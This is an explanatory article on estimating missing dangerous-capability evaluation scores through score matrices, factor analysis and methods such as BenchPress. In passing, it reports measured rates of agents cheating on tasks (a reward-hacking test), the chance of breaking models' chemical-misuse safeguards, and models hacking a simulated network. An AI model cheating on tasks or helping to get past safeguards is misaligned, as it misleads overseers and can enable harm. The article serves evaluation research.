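# Predicting untested dangerous capabilities from AI evaluation results

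## What does it mean to predict a capability nobody has tested?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test AI models for skills that could help a person, or the model itself, cause serious harm. The main areas are chemistry and biology, cyber attack, AI research, and autonomy (for instance, whether a model can copy itself to new computers). The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of such testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's researchers ask a model more than 280 open-ended questions each on biology and chemistry. They also have models write laboratory protocols, which they score for feasibility, and test whether models can break into simulated computer networks.

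Nobody runs every test on every model, but results on different tests tend to be correlated. For example, a model that does well on one programming test usually does well on another. Statistical methods can use this pattern to estimate missing results. Most of the measured evidence for such estimates comes from ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests of skills like coding and mathematics. This evidence doesn't establish whether the same methods work for dangerous capabilities.

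### Why results are missing

Cost explains many of the gaps. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one academic project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once. Running each eight times to measure the models' reliability would cost about $320,000. The project's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), reports that the team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on a web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

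Those are ordinary benchmarks. For tests of hazards, building the test can be much of the expense. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest hacking test so far, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then cost only $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Cheap runs may mismeasure capability, since AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing budget changes the result. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, puts thorough evaluation at millions of dollars a year, while the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold annually, so a capability that is too expensive to test properly this year may be cheap to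 use next year.

Access is another obstacle. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block certain questions and answers, so finding out what a model can do often requires a version without those safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often can only send prompts and read the replies. Time is also short. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Developers have reasons for caution. A leaked list of weaknesses in the filters would help attackers, an evaluator could misuse a model that refuses nothing, and supervising outsiders takes staff.

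Some test results are never published. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. AISI publishes trends without naming the models behind them, and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. An outsider compiling a table of results can't tell an unpublished score from a test that nobody ran, because both leave a blank.

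New models also arrive faster than evaluators can test them. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models to find their weaknesses, publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists five model reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. The tracker has reports on 78 models, but its test of safeguards against chemical misuse covers only 54 of them, and its test of cheating by agents covers only 20.

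### Four different gaps

A score matrix is a table with one row per AI model and one column per test. The matrix below uses invented models and tests. Each number is the percentage of a test's tasks that the model solved, and a dash marks a result nobody has.

| Model | Coding | Science questions | Lab protocols | Hacking puzzles | Research replication | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
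| Alder | 41 | 52 | 30 | 22 | – | 0 |
| Birch | 58 | 63 | – | 37 | – | 0 |
| Cedar | 66 | 71 | 49 | 45 | – | 0 |
| Dogwood | 79 | 80 | 61 | 62 | 18 | 0 |
| Elm | 85 | – | – | – | – | – |

Estimating the empty cells from the filled ones is called matrix completion, and some empty cells are much harder to estimate than others.

Birch has no score for lab protocols, but it has scores on four other tests, and three other models have lab protocol scores. On coding, science questions and hacking puzzles, Birch's scores are 68%, 58% and 65% of the way from Alder's to Cedar's, an average of 64%. Going 64% of the way from Alder's 30 to Cedar's 49 on lab protocols gives an estimate of 42. Real methods are more careful but use the same kind of reasoning. In this example, the estimate falls within the range of known results.

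**A new model with few results.** Elm has just come out, and its only score is higher than any other model's, so estimating the rest of its row probably means extrapolating beyond the data. One score also can't show whether Elm is better at everything or its developer just trained it heavily on code. If Elm had no scores at all, the prediction would be a cold start, the term for a prediction about a model or test with no recorded results. For a new model, a practical solution is to run a few cheap tests first. *PACE* (2026) used small sets of inexpensive questions to predict models' scores on four costly agent benchmarks, with an average error below 4% and for less than 1% of the cost of the full tests. Those were ordinary benchmarks, not tests of dangerous capabilities.

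**A new test with few or no results.** Research replication has one score, Dogwood's 18. The matrix doesn't show whether the test is hard or Dogwood is unusually bad at it, or which older tests the new one resembles. A few more runs would help if the test is available. If the test has no results, any prediction has to use information from outside the matrix, such as a description of the tasks.

All four older models have a score in the cyber range column, but it is the least useful column in the table because every score is zero. Dogwood may have failed at the last step and Alder at the first, and the column would not show the difference. Since the scores never vary, they can't correlate with any other column, and a method that fits them well will tend to predict zero for Elm too.

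Predictions about untested capabilities can be badly wrong, as the Zero Energy range shows. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models solved the range in every run they completed. AISI, which built the range, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget. That prediction came from judgement rather than a statistical method, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone would have given no warning either. Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) includes 48 computer-science tasks, 16 of which none of its 12 agents passes. When every model tested fails a task, the results set a lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit.

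### How an estimate works, in outline

Correlation measures how closely two columns move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, a model's score on one test determines its score on the other, and at 0 the scores have no straight-line relation. In the invented table, coding and hacking puzzles correlate at 0.99 over the four models that have both scores, a much stronger correlation than real results usually show.

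A latent factor is an unobserved quantity that accounts for such a correlation. Suppose each model has one hidden number for general skill, and each test has a number for how strongly that skill raises its scores. Alder has little of the skill and Dogwood has plenty, so Dogwood scores higher on every test that depends on it. The method infers the skill from the filled cells and then uses it to estimate the empty ones. A latent factor may only summarize which scores are correlated, without corresponding to anything inside the AI models.

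Researchers check their estimates with held-out scores. They hide a known result from the method, say Cedar's 45 on hacking puzzles, and compare the prediction with it. A prediction of 47 would be 2 points off, and repeating this over many cells gives a typical error. The figure from *PACE* comes from a check of this kind. The method can only be checked this way where somebody has already run the test. In the cyber range column, the only scores available to hide are zeros, which are easy to predict, so getting them right is almost no evidence that the method works.

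### Score, capability and hazard

A prediction can be about a test score, the capability behind the score, or a hazard in the world, and people often confuse the three. The score on Zero Energy, for example, is the share of runs in which the model recovers the scrambled password of a particular administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered it in all 12 attempts.

The capability is the more general skill of breaking into well-defended networks without human help. The score is good evidence of that skill but not the same thing. Help Net Security notes that a router misconfiguration gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended, which makes them look more capable, while better tools or larger budgets might have improved their results.

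The hazard is that somebody uses this skill to cripple a real organisation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes measuring how much closer a capability brings a particular actor to a specified harm. That depends on what the actor already has and which barriers remain, and Zero Energy had no human defenders. Matrix completion estimates scores. Inferring a capability from a score requires an argument about what the test measures, and inferring a hazard requires facts about the world that the matrix doesn't contain.

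Three more terms matter here, because a low score has several possible causes.

- **Capability** is what a model can do when it is well prompted and equipped. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards of the models it tested on Zero Energy because it wanted to see this.
- **Propensity** is what a model tends to do, including whether it refuses. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4%. That figure gives no indication of how much useful chemistry the model could supply if it complied.
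- **Elicitation** is the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. In late 2024, AISI found, the best software built around a model to help it work in steps raised average success on a standard programming benchmark by almost 40% over the strongest model with minimal support.

A score of 20 may mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused most of the questions, or that the testers gave it poor tools. A prediction method will learn the wrong pattern from a matrix that mixes these cases. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological hazards and measured three things separately: what the models know, how well they resist persistent manipulation, and how usable their answers are when they comply. The correlations between the three were weak to moderate, from 0.33 to 0.56, though twelve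 models are too few to estimate them precisely. Jin and colleagues count all three as parts of "dangerous capability", which is reasonable for studying what an attacker can extract from a commercial service. The narrower sense is safer for prediction, because a model's knowledge is a poor predictor of whether it will refuse.

### When the data hold more than scores

A score matrix records only links between models and tests, while multi-relational data include other kinds of link too. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, records that Google DeepMind developed Gemini 4 Neon, that the model scored 8.0% on Reward Hacking (the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete a task), and that this test belongs to the risk area "loss of control". The developer, model, test and risk area form a graph, which is a set of points joined by labelled links. Link prediction means estimating whether an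 unrecorded link exists in such a graph, or what value it has.

The extra links could help most where the matrix has the fewest scores. A new model already has a developer, and a new test already has a hazard it is meant to measure, so a method can use results from the developer's other models or from older tests of the same hazard. How much those results help varies. Gray Swan's Reward Hacking scores are 0.8% and 1.1% for two OpenAI models with the same date, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, but 8.0% and 18.6% for two Google models dated six days apart, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These scores measure behaviour, and scores that measure skill may not follow the same pattern. Unlike a score, the link between a test and a hazard records someone's judgement about what the test is for.

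Interest in more efficient ways of finding dangerous capabilities extends beyond the people who develop them. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) judge in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from eleven countries, that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. One research frontier they list is efficiently inferring "rare or suppressed" capabilities that are hard to elicit in the laboratory, but they do not specify a method. Estimating missing scores from recorded ones is a candidate, although an awkward one, since rare or suppressed capabilities are the least likely to affect a model's other results. How accurately can recorded results predict missing dangerous-capability results, for which of the four gaps, and when is such a prediction good enough to act on?

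## Why do scores on different tests rise and fall together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability explained this, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). AI models show the same pattern across benchmarks. The cause matters when estimating missing scores, because a correlation that comes from current training methods could weaken when developers change them. Nearly all of the evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks.

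### Reducing many scores to a few numbers

Principal component analysis replaces a model's scores with a few weighted sums of them. The analyst first rescales the tests so that their scores all have the same spread, then chooses one weight per test so that the weighted sum varies as much as possible from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. Analysts usually keep only the few components that vary most.

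If every pair among K tests has the same correlation, r, the first component explains (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variance (the differences between models). In the invented table above, coding and hacking puzzles correlate at 0.99, so one component would explain 99.5% of the variance in those two tests. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.73 would give 75%. Even uncorrelated tests give 1/K, which is 25% for four tests, so a large share from a few tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

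Factor analysis starts from an equation for how the scores arise:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's test scores, f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, and L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each ability raises each test score. The last term, e, is the part of each score specific to that test. For example, if one general ability has a loading of 0.8 on a test, it explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in that test's scores, and the other 36% comes from e.

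Principal component analysis in effect sets e to zero, so quirks like an unusual answer format end up in the components, as Kearns (2025) explains in his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. That could hurt prediction, since a quirk of one test gives no information about a different one. With either method, analysts name a factor by looking at which tests load on it.

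### How many factors are there?

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models, using results for 29 models on HELM, a Stanford collection of language tests. They found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Kearns notes that the three factors fit the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, though Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few models.

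In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from the Hugging Face website and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Every pair of their 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. They had expected four separate abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, but a statistical model with those four produced impossible values. A version that worked had a general factor and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

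I expect a broader set of tests to give a lower figure. Nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, a single collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and three of them correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Test length also matters, because shorter tests have more random error, which lowers the measured correlation. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.

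In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI analysed newer and more varied benchmarks. The first component explained only about half the variance, though all its weights were positive and similar in size. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they did well at agentic tasks (tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer) but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI had first filled gaps in the data using results from similar models, which may have created some of this structure.

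### Two factors in a public score matrix

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They filled 2,604 cells, or 23.3% of the matrix. They concluded that it behaves as if it had rank 2, where rank means the number of latent factors that a matrix model uses. (They also report that Ilić and Gignac's general factor explained 85% of the variance, but the original paper gives 65.6%.)

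They checked the rank by predicting held-out scores with different numbers of factors. The error was smallest with two factors and grew when they used more. Two factors also did best in a harder version, where they learned the shared pattern from older models and predicted scores for newer ones. The next section explains how this kind of method predicts missing scores.

Their other check used blocks of the matrix with no gaps, so they didn't have to estimate anything. They measured how much of each block's variance one or two components explained. The last column below is a limit set by the block's size.

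| Benchmarks | Models | One component | Two components | Most components possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 4 |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 6 |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 5 |

This is decent evidence for a simple structure, but the blocks are small. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two components explaining 95.9% of the variance is less surprising than it would be for 84 models. The held-out check is also limited by the number of scores. A rank-2 description of the whole matrix needs about 434 numbers (two for each model and benchmark), and a rank-5 description needs about 1,085, which is a lot to estimate from 2,604 scores. Two factors may predict best because the data are too sparse to estimate a third. I think these data support a rank-2 description, but they don't establish that AI models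 have only two abilities.

The larger factor represents general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction, and it ranks models much as their average scores do, with a rank correlation of 0.893. On reported scores alone, 131 of the benchmarks also correlate positively with this factor, so the pattern doesn't depend much on the filled-in cells. The smaller factor represents a lean towards certain kinds of task, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other. It doesn't rank models by strength. For example, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores higher on it than GPT-5.5.

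Epoch AI's second component and Zeng and Papailiopoulos's component both separate models by what they are good at, but Epoch AI found agentic tasks and mathematics at opposite ends, whereas Zeng and Papailiopoulos found agentic search and mathematics together. The general factor appears in every large study, but the smaller factors seem to depend on which tests and models the researchers included.

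### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

If one factor explains most of the variance, a single number per model should be a useful summary. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides such a number and covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and adapts item response theory, a family of models from educational testing that predict the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch AI applies this approach to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

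Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

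Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the recorded scores. It uses models that took several benchmarks to link those benchmarks, much as you could use students who sat two exams to tell which was harder. It can then compare models that never took the same test. It also calculates a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because very low or very high scores give little information about capability. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

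The index assumes a single scale, so it isn't independent evidence that one ability exists. It predicts identical scores for any two models with the same capability number, even if one is much better at coding and the other at mathematics. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field.

Epoch AI also publishes versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the cyber version needed 34 extra benchmarks, because the main index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. The main index therefore gives very little direct evidence about hacking. The separate versions don't show whether hacking skill is growing faster than general capability, because Epoch AI rescales them all to grow at the same overall pace.

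### One ability, or several things improving together?

The simplest explanation is that AI models have a common ability, and that a developer who raises it makes the model better at almost everything. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" possibility. Early language models seemed to fit this explanation, because training them to predict ordinary web text improved their performance on many language tasks that had previously needed specialised systems. Scores also correlate across subjects. In Epoch AI's data on 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation is 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

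Epoch AI calls the alternative "contingent", meaning that the abilities are separate and a developer has to work on each one, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that do everything. The two possibilities produce similar tables of scores. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It regards heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. I agree that both favour this view, though a developer might buy specialised data even if general ability existed, to improve a product faster.

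Model size and release date could also create a correlation, because larger models and newer models tend to do better on most tests. Suppose coding and vision scores are unrelated among models released in the same year, and each model scores 5 points above or below that year's average on each test. If both averages rise by 20 points a year, the correlation over three years of models is 0.91. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks with sparse results over a long period show higher correlations for this reason.

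Comparing models from the same period reduces the effect of release date. Krakauer compared eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 on four older benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 and the first component explained 92% of the variance, so release date can't fully explain why scores rise and fall together. However, those models still differed a lot in size, and most developers were training them in similar ways.

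### Does the general factor just measure size?

Ilić and Gignac found that their general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that serve as a common measure of its size. Kearns argues that this is no coincidence. Psychologists can leave size out of their equations because humans have no published design specification that predicts their test scores, but language models have one. If an analyst leaves it out, the method will extract whatever factor explains the most variance, and because size affects nearly every test, the resulting "ability" may be little more than a stand-in for the parameter count.

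Kearns tested whether the general factor is only model size, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the scores predicted from each model's size alone, so by this measure size accounts for about a quarter of the average correlation. The first principal component of the remaining scores would still explain about half their variance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the general factor is only size. However, parameter count is a rough measure of scale, and release date or the computing used in training could explain some of the remaining correlation.

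An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that all the factors explained together. Of the 19 subtasks, 15 loaded more heavily on this factor than on any other. Model size explained 47% of the variation in this factor between models.

Kearns's own method, the structured capabilities model, lets an AI model's size influence its abilities directly and its scores only through those abilities. Each ability has a part that the logarithm of the parameter count predicts and a part that it doesn't. The abilities then determine the scores, with a separate error term for each subtask.

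The other change is to the scores themselves. Scores flatten out near their floor and ceiling, so Kearns converts them using this formula:

converted score = β + (1/α) × ln((score − c) / (1 − score))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and c is the score a model would get by guessing. On a yes/no task c is 0.5, so a score of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and the logarithm is zero. The parameters β and α adjust for the subtask's difficulty and slope.

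With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared. Three factors remained. The largest explained 41% of the shared variance and covered tasks like counting objects and reading simple tables. The second explained 36% and covered sarcasm and logical deduction, and the third explained 14% and covered long chains of reasoning. Kearns concludes that size produced the illusion of a general factor in earlier studies.

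I think his results support that conclusion less strongly than he suggests. He also fitted a version with converted scores and no size term, and its main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with the size term. Converting the scores seems to have removed the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. Adding size improved two statistics that weigh fit against complexity, but it slightly worsened all four that measure fit alone.

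Kearns's prediction test is more relevant to missing scores. He hid one subtask at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the bottom 80% of scores on the hidden subtask to learn how they depended on those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. This is demanding because the predicted scores are higher than any used to learn that relationship.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error, bottom 80% | Average squared error, top 20% |
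|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

These errors are on the converted scale, so they don't translate into score points. Kearns's method beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap on the top scores comes from a single subtask about the order of events. Both methods beat parameter count alone by a much larger margin. Whatever the factors should be called, scores on other tests contain a lot of information that the parameter count doesn't.

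The method is also limited because it needs parameter counts, which developers of many leading models don't publish. Kearns used only open models and multiple-choice subtasks, so his results provide little evidence about agents that use tools and none about hazards.

### When training habits change

Suppose a statistical model learns that two tests correlate at 0.90. Knowing a model's score on one test then shrinks the typical uncertainty about the other by 56%. At a correlation of 0.43, it shrinks the uncertainty by only 10%. (The remaining uncertainty is √(1 − r²) of the original spread.)

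In Krakauer's data, the average correlation among four benchmarks was 0.90 for models from 2023 and early 2024. It fell to 0.43 for models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92% to 64%. A method fitted to the older models would have kept making confident predictions after the relationship those predictions relied on had weakened.

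This is limited evidence because the later group has only four models. With four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance, even if the scores are random. The older benchmarks were also approaching their ceilings, and correlations shrink when every model scores about the same. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a strong general factor in a much larger matrix in which most of the models reason at length, so the pattern survived this change in training. The safer conclusion is that particular correlations can weaken quickly while models still improve on most tests.

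These explanations lead to different predictions about dangerous capabilities. If the scores reflect one common ability, a model's general scores should help predict skills its developer never trained. If model size is responsible, the scores should help separate large models from small ones, but not two models of the same size. If developers are improving many skills at once, the scores help only while the dangerous skill is among them. A developer that removed virology papers from its training data could lower its model's skill in virology with little effect on its mathematics scores. Another that trained heavily on software security could raise its model's hacking skill far above the level expected from its other scores. An estimate based on older models would miss both changes.

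Epoch AI suggests telling the explanations apart by finding a test of something unusual that no model has trained for, and checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Secret hazard tests are probably among the best candidates, since developers can't train on tasks they have never seen. However, outsiders can't match AISI's results to the same models' ordinary benchmark scores, because AISI doesn't name the models.

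## How does matrix factorisation fill in a missing score?

Matrix factorisation describes each AI model and each test with a few numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers to estimate the empty cells of a score matrix. So far, researchers have measured its accuracy mainly on ordinary benchmarks.

### One factor and three models

Suppose models A, B and C have all taken a general test, but only A and B have taken a cyber test.

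| Model | General test | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 |
| B | 73 | 40 |
| C | 88 | – |

If both scores depended linearly on one latent factor, all three models would lie on a straight line when you plot one test against the other. Two models are enough to fix that line. From A to B, the general score rises by 23 points and the cyber score by 20, or 0.87 cyber points per general point. C scores 15 points above B on the general test, so its predicted cyber score is 40 + 15 × 0.87 = 53.

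A straight line works badly near the ends of the scale. This one gives −2 to a model that scores 25 on the general test, and only 63 to a model with a perfect general score. Researchers often avoid this by converting each score s to its logit, a simpler version of the conversion that Kearns used:

logit(s) = ln(s / (100 − s))

A score of 50 has a logit of 0, and the logit grows without limit as the score approaches 100. The general scores of A, B and C become 0, 0.99 and 1.99, so C is now about as far above B as B is above A. The cyber scores of A and B become −1.39 and −0.41. The rest of the arithmetic is the same as before:

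- The slope is (−0.41 + 1.39) / (0.99 − 0) = 0.99.
- C's predicted logit is −0.41 + 0.99 × (1.99 − 0.99) = 0.58.
- Converting back, C's predicted score is 100 / (1 + e^(−0.58)) = 64.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 60 on the cyber score and treats any result at or above it as evidence of a dangerous capability. The raw line puts C below the threshold, while the logit line puts it above. Both lines pass exactly through A and B, so we can't tell from the known scores which is right. The logit line is the better default because its predictions always stay between 0 and 100, but it is still extrapolating, since C has a higher general score than any model with a cyber result.

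The prediction is also sensitive to small errors. If B had scored 36 on the cyber test instead of 40, the logit line would give C 56, which is below the threshold of 60. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same benchmark with different testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points. With a threshold of 60, the sensible response is to run the cyber test on C. With a threshold of 90, the choice of line would matter much less.

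Epoch AI's index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, is a single-factor method of this kind. Its formula implies that the logit of a model's expected score equals the benchmark's slope times the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

### The BenchPress method, step by step

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a method called BenchPress for their matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. It first converts percentage scores to logits. Scores of exactly 0 and 100 have infinite logits, so BenchPress moves them slightly inwards before converting them. A few benchmarks use other scales, such as the Codeforces rating for competitive programming, and BenchPress leaves those scores as they are.

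Moving the zeros makes little difference on most ordinary benchmarks, but it could make a large difference on a hard test that many models fail completely. The logit is −4.6 if you move a zero to 1% and −6.9 if you move it to 0.1%.

Next, BenchPress standardises each benchmark's column by subtracting the average of the known scores and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. A value of 1 then means that the model scored one standard deviation above the average of the models tested. Without this step, benchmarks with widely spread scores would dominate the fit. The step fails for a column in which every score is the same, like the invented cyber range, because the standard deviation is zero.

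BenchPress predicts the standardised score of model m on benchmark b with this formula:

x̂(m,b) = x̄ + (x̄(m) − x̄) + (x̄(b) − x̄) + u₁(m)v₁(b) + u₂(m)v₂(b)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x̂(m,b) is the predicted score.
- x̄ is the average of all the known scores, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos call the global level.
- x̄(m) is the average of model m's known scores, and x̄(m) − x̄ is the model offset.
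- x̄(b) is the average of benchmark b's known scores, and x̄(b) − x̄ is the benchmark offset.
- u₁(m) and u₂(m) are model m's values on two latent factors.
- v₁(b) and v₂(b) measure how strongly those factors affect benchmark b. The two products together are the rank-2 correction.

Standardising sets every column's average to zero, so the global level and the benchmark offsets are also zero. In practice, the prediction is the model's average standardised score plus the correction. BenchPress therefore describes each model with three numbers, one average and two factor values. The evidence for rank 2 came from a different method, Soft-Impute, which has no model offsets. Zeng and Papailiopoulos didn't test other ranks for BenchPress itself.

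The model's average depends on which tests it took. If only the strongest models take a test, a typical result is impressive but gets a standardised score of about zero. The correction has to compensate for this. This could matter for hazard tests, which evaluators run mostly on the most capable models.

BenchPress finds the factor values by minimising this quantity:

Σ (x(m,b) − x̂(m,b))² + λ(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²)

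The sum covers only the filled cells, and x(m,b) is the known score in each. U is the table of all the models' factor values, V is the table of all the benchmarks' factor values, and ‖U‖² and ‖V‖² are the sums of the squares of their entries. λ sets the strength of a penalty on large values, and BenchPress uses λ = 0.1. Without the penalty, a model with only a few known scores could get extreme factor values that match those scores perfectly but give absurd predictions for its missing ones.

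The unknown values in U multiply the unknown values in V, so there is no simple formula for the best values of both at once. Alternating least squares solves this by fixing one table and solving for the other. With V fixed, finding a model's values is an ordinary regression. For a single factor the answer is:

u(m) = Σ v(b) r(m,b) / (Σ v(b)² + λ)

Here r(m,b) is a known score minus the offsets, and the sums cover the benchmarks the model has taken.

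For example, suppose a model's standardised scores are 1.1 on a coding benchmark and 0.1 on a mathematics benchmark. Its average is 0.6, so r is 0.5 for coding and −0.5 for mathematics. If the factor measures a lean towards coding, with v = 1 for coding and v = −1 for mathematics, then u = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 1 + 0.1) = 0.48. On a hacking test with v = 0.5, the correction is 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24, and the predicted standardised score is 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84.

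BenchPress then fixes U, solves for V with the same kind of formula, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. Neither step can make the fit worse, but the final answer may depend on the starting values, so BenchPress runs the procedure from ten random starting points and averages the completed matrices.

The last step reverses the first two. Suppose the hacking test's known logits average −0.4 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The prediction of 0.84 becomes 0.84 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.61 in logits, which is a score of 65. The model's average alone would have predicted a score of 58, so the lean towards coding adds 7 points.

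In a cold start, BenchPress has almost no data to predict from. For a model with no scores, the best it can predict is each benchmark's average, and a benchmark with no scores has no average to use.

### Other ways to fill the gaps

Soft-Impute starts by putting a guess in every empty cell. It then applies singular value decomposition, which splits the full table into factors and orders them by how much of the variation they explain. The version that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested keeps the top two factors, rebuilds the table from them, and puts the known scores back. The cells that were empty now contain better guesses, and the method repeats these steps until the guesses stop changing. The original Soft-Impute shrinks every factor's size by a fixed amount and drops those that reach zero, instead of keeping a set number of them.

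Nuclear norm minimisation doesn't require the analyst to choose the number of factors. It looks for a full table Z that minimises this quantity:

½ Σ (Z(m,b) − x(m,b))² + λ‖Z‖*

The first part measures how far Z is from the known scores. The nuclear norm, ‖Z‖*, is the sum of the sizes of Z's factors. A larger λ pushes the smaller factors to zero, which leaves a simpler table. This problem is convex, so the calculation can't get stuck in a false minimum. Alternating least squares, by contrast, can give different answers from different starting points.

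Probabilistic matrix factorisation treats each score as a random draw from a bell curve centred on the product of the model's factor values and the test's factor values. It also treats the factor values as draws from bell curves centred on zero. The most probable factor values are those that minimise the squared error plus a penalty, as in BenchPress but without the offsets. The probabilistic version can also estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

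Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, applied this method to 108 models that work with images and text, on 176 datasets. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo to generate many plausible sets of factor values. Each set gives an estimate of a missing score, and the standard deviation of several hundred estimates measures the uncertainty. If the estimates for one missing score mostly fall between 40 and 48, and those for another between 20 and 70, the second test is the better one to run next. Zhao and colleagues found that running the most uncertain tests first reduced the errors much faster than choosing tests at random.

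The basic method did worse than predicting the average score when fewer than 10% of the cells had results. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by adding information about the models and datasets, such as which image-processing component a model uses. The uncertainty estimates depend on the method's assumptions, and would probably be too small for a column of zeros like the invented cyber range.

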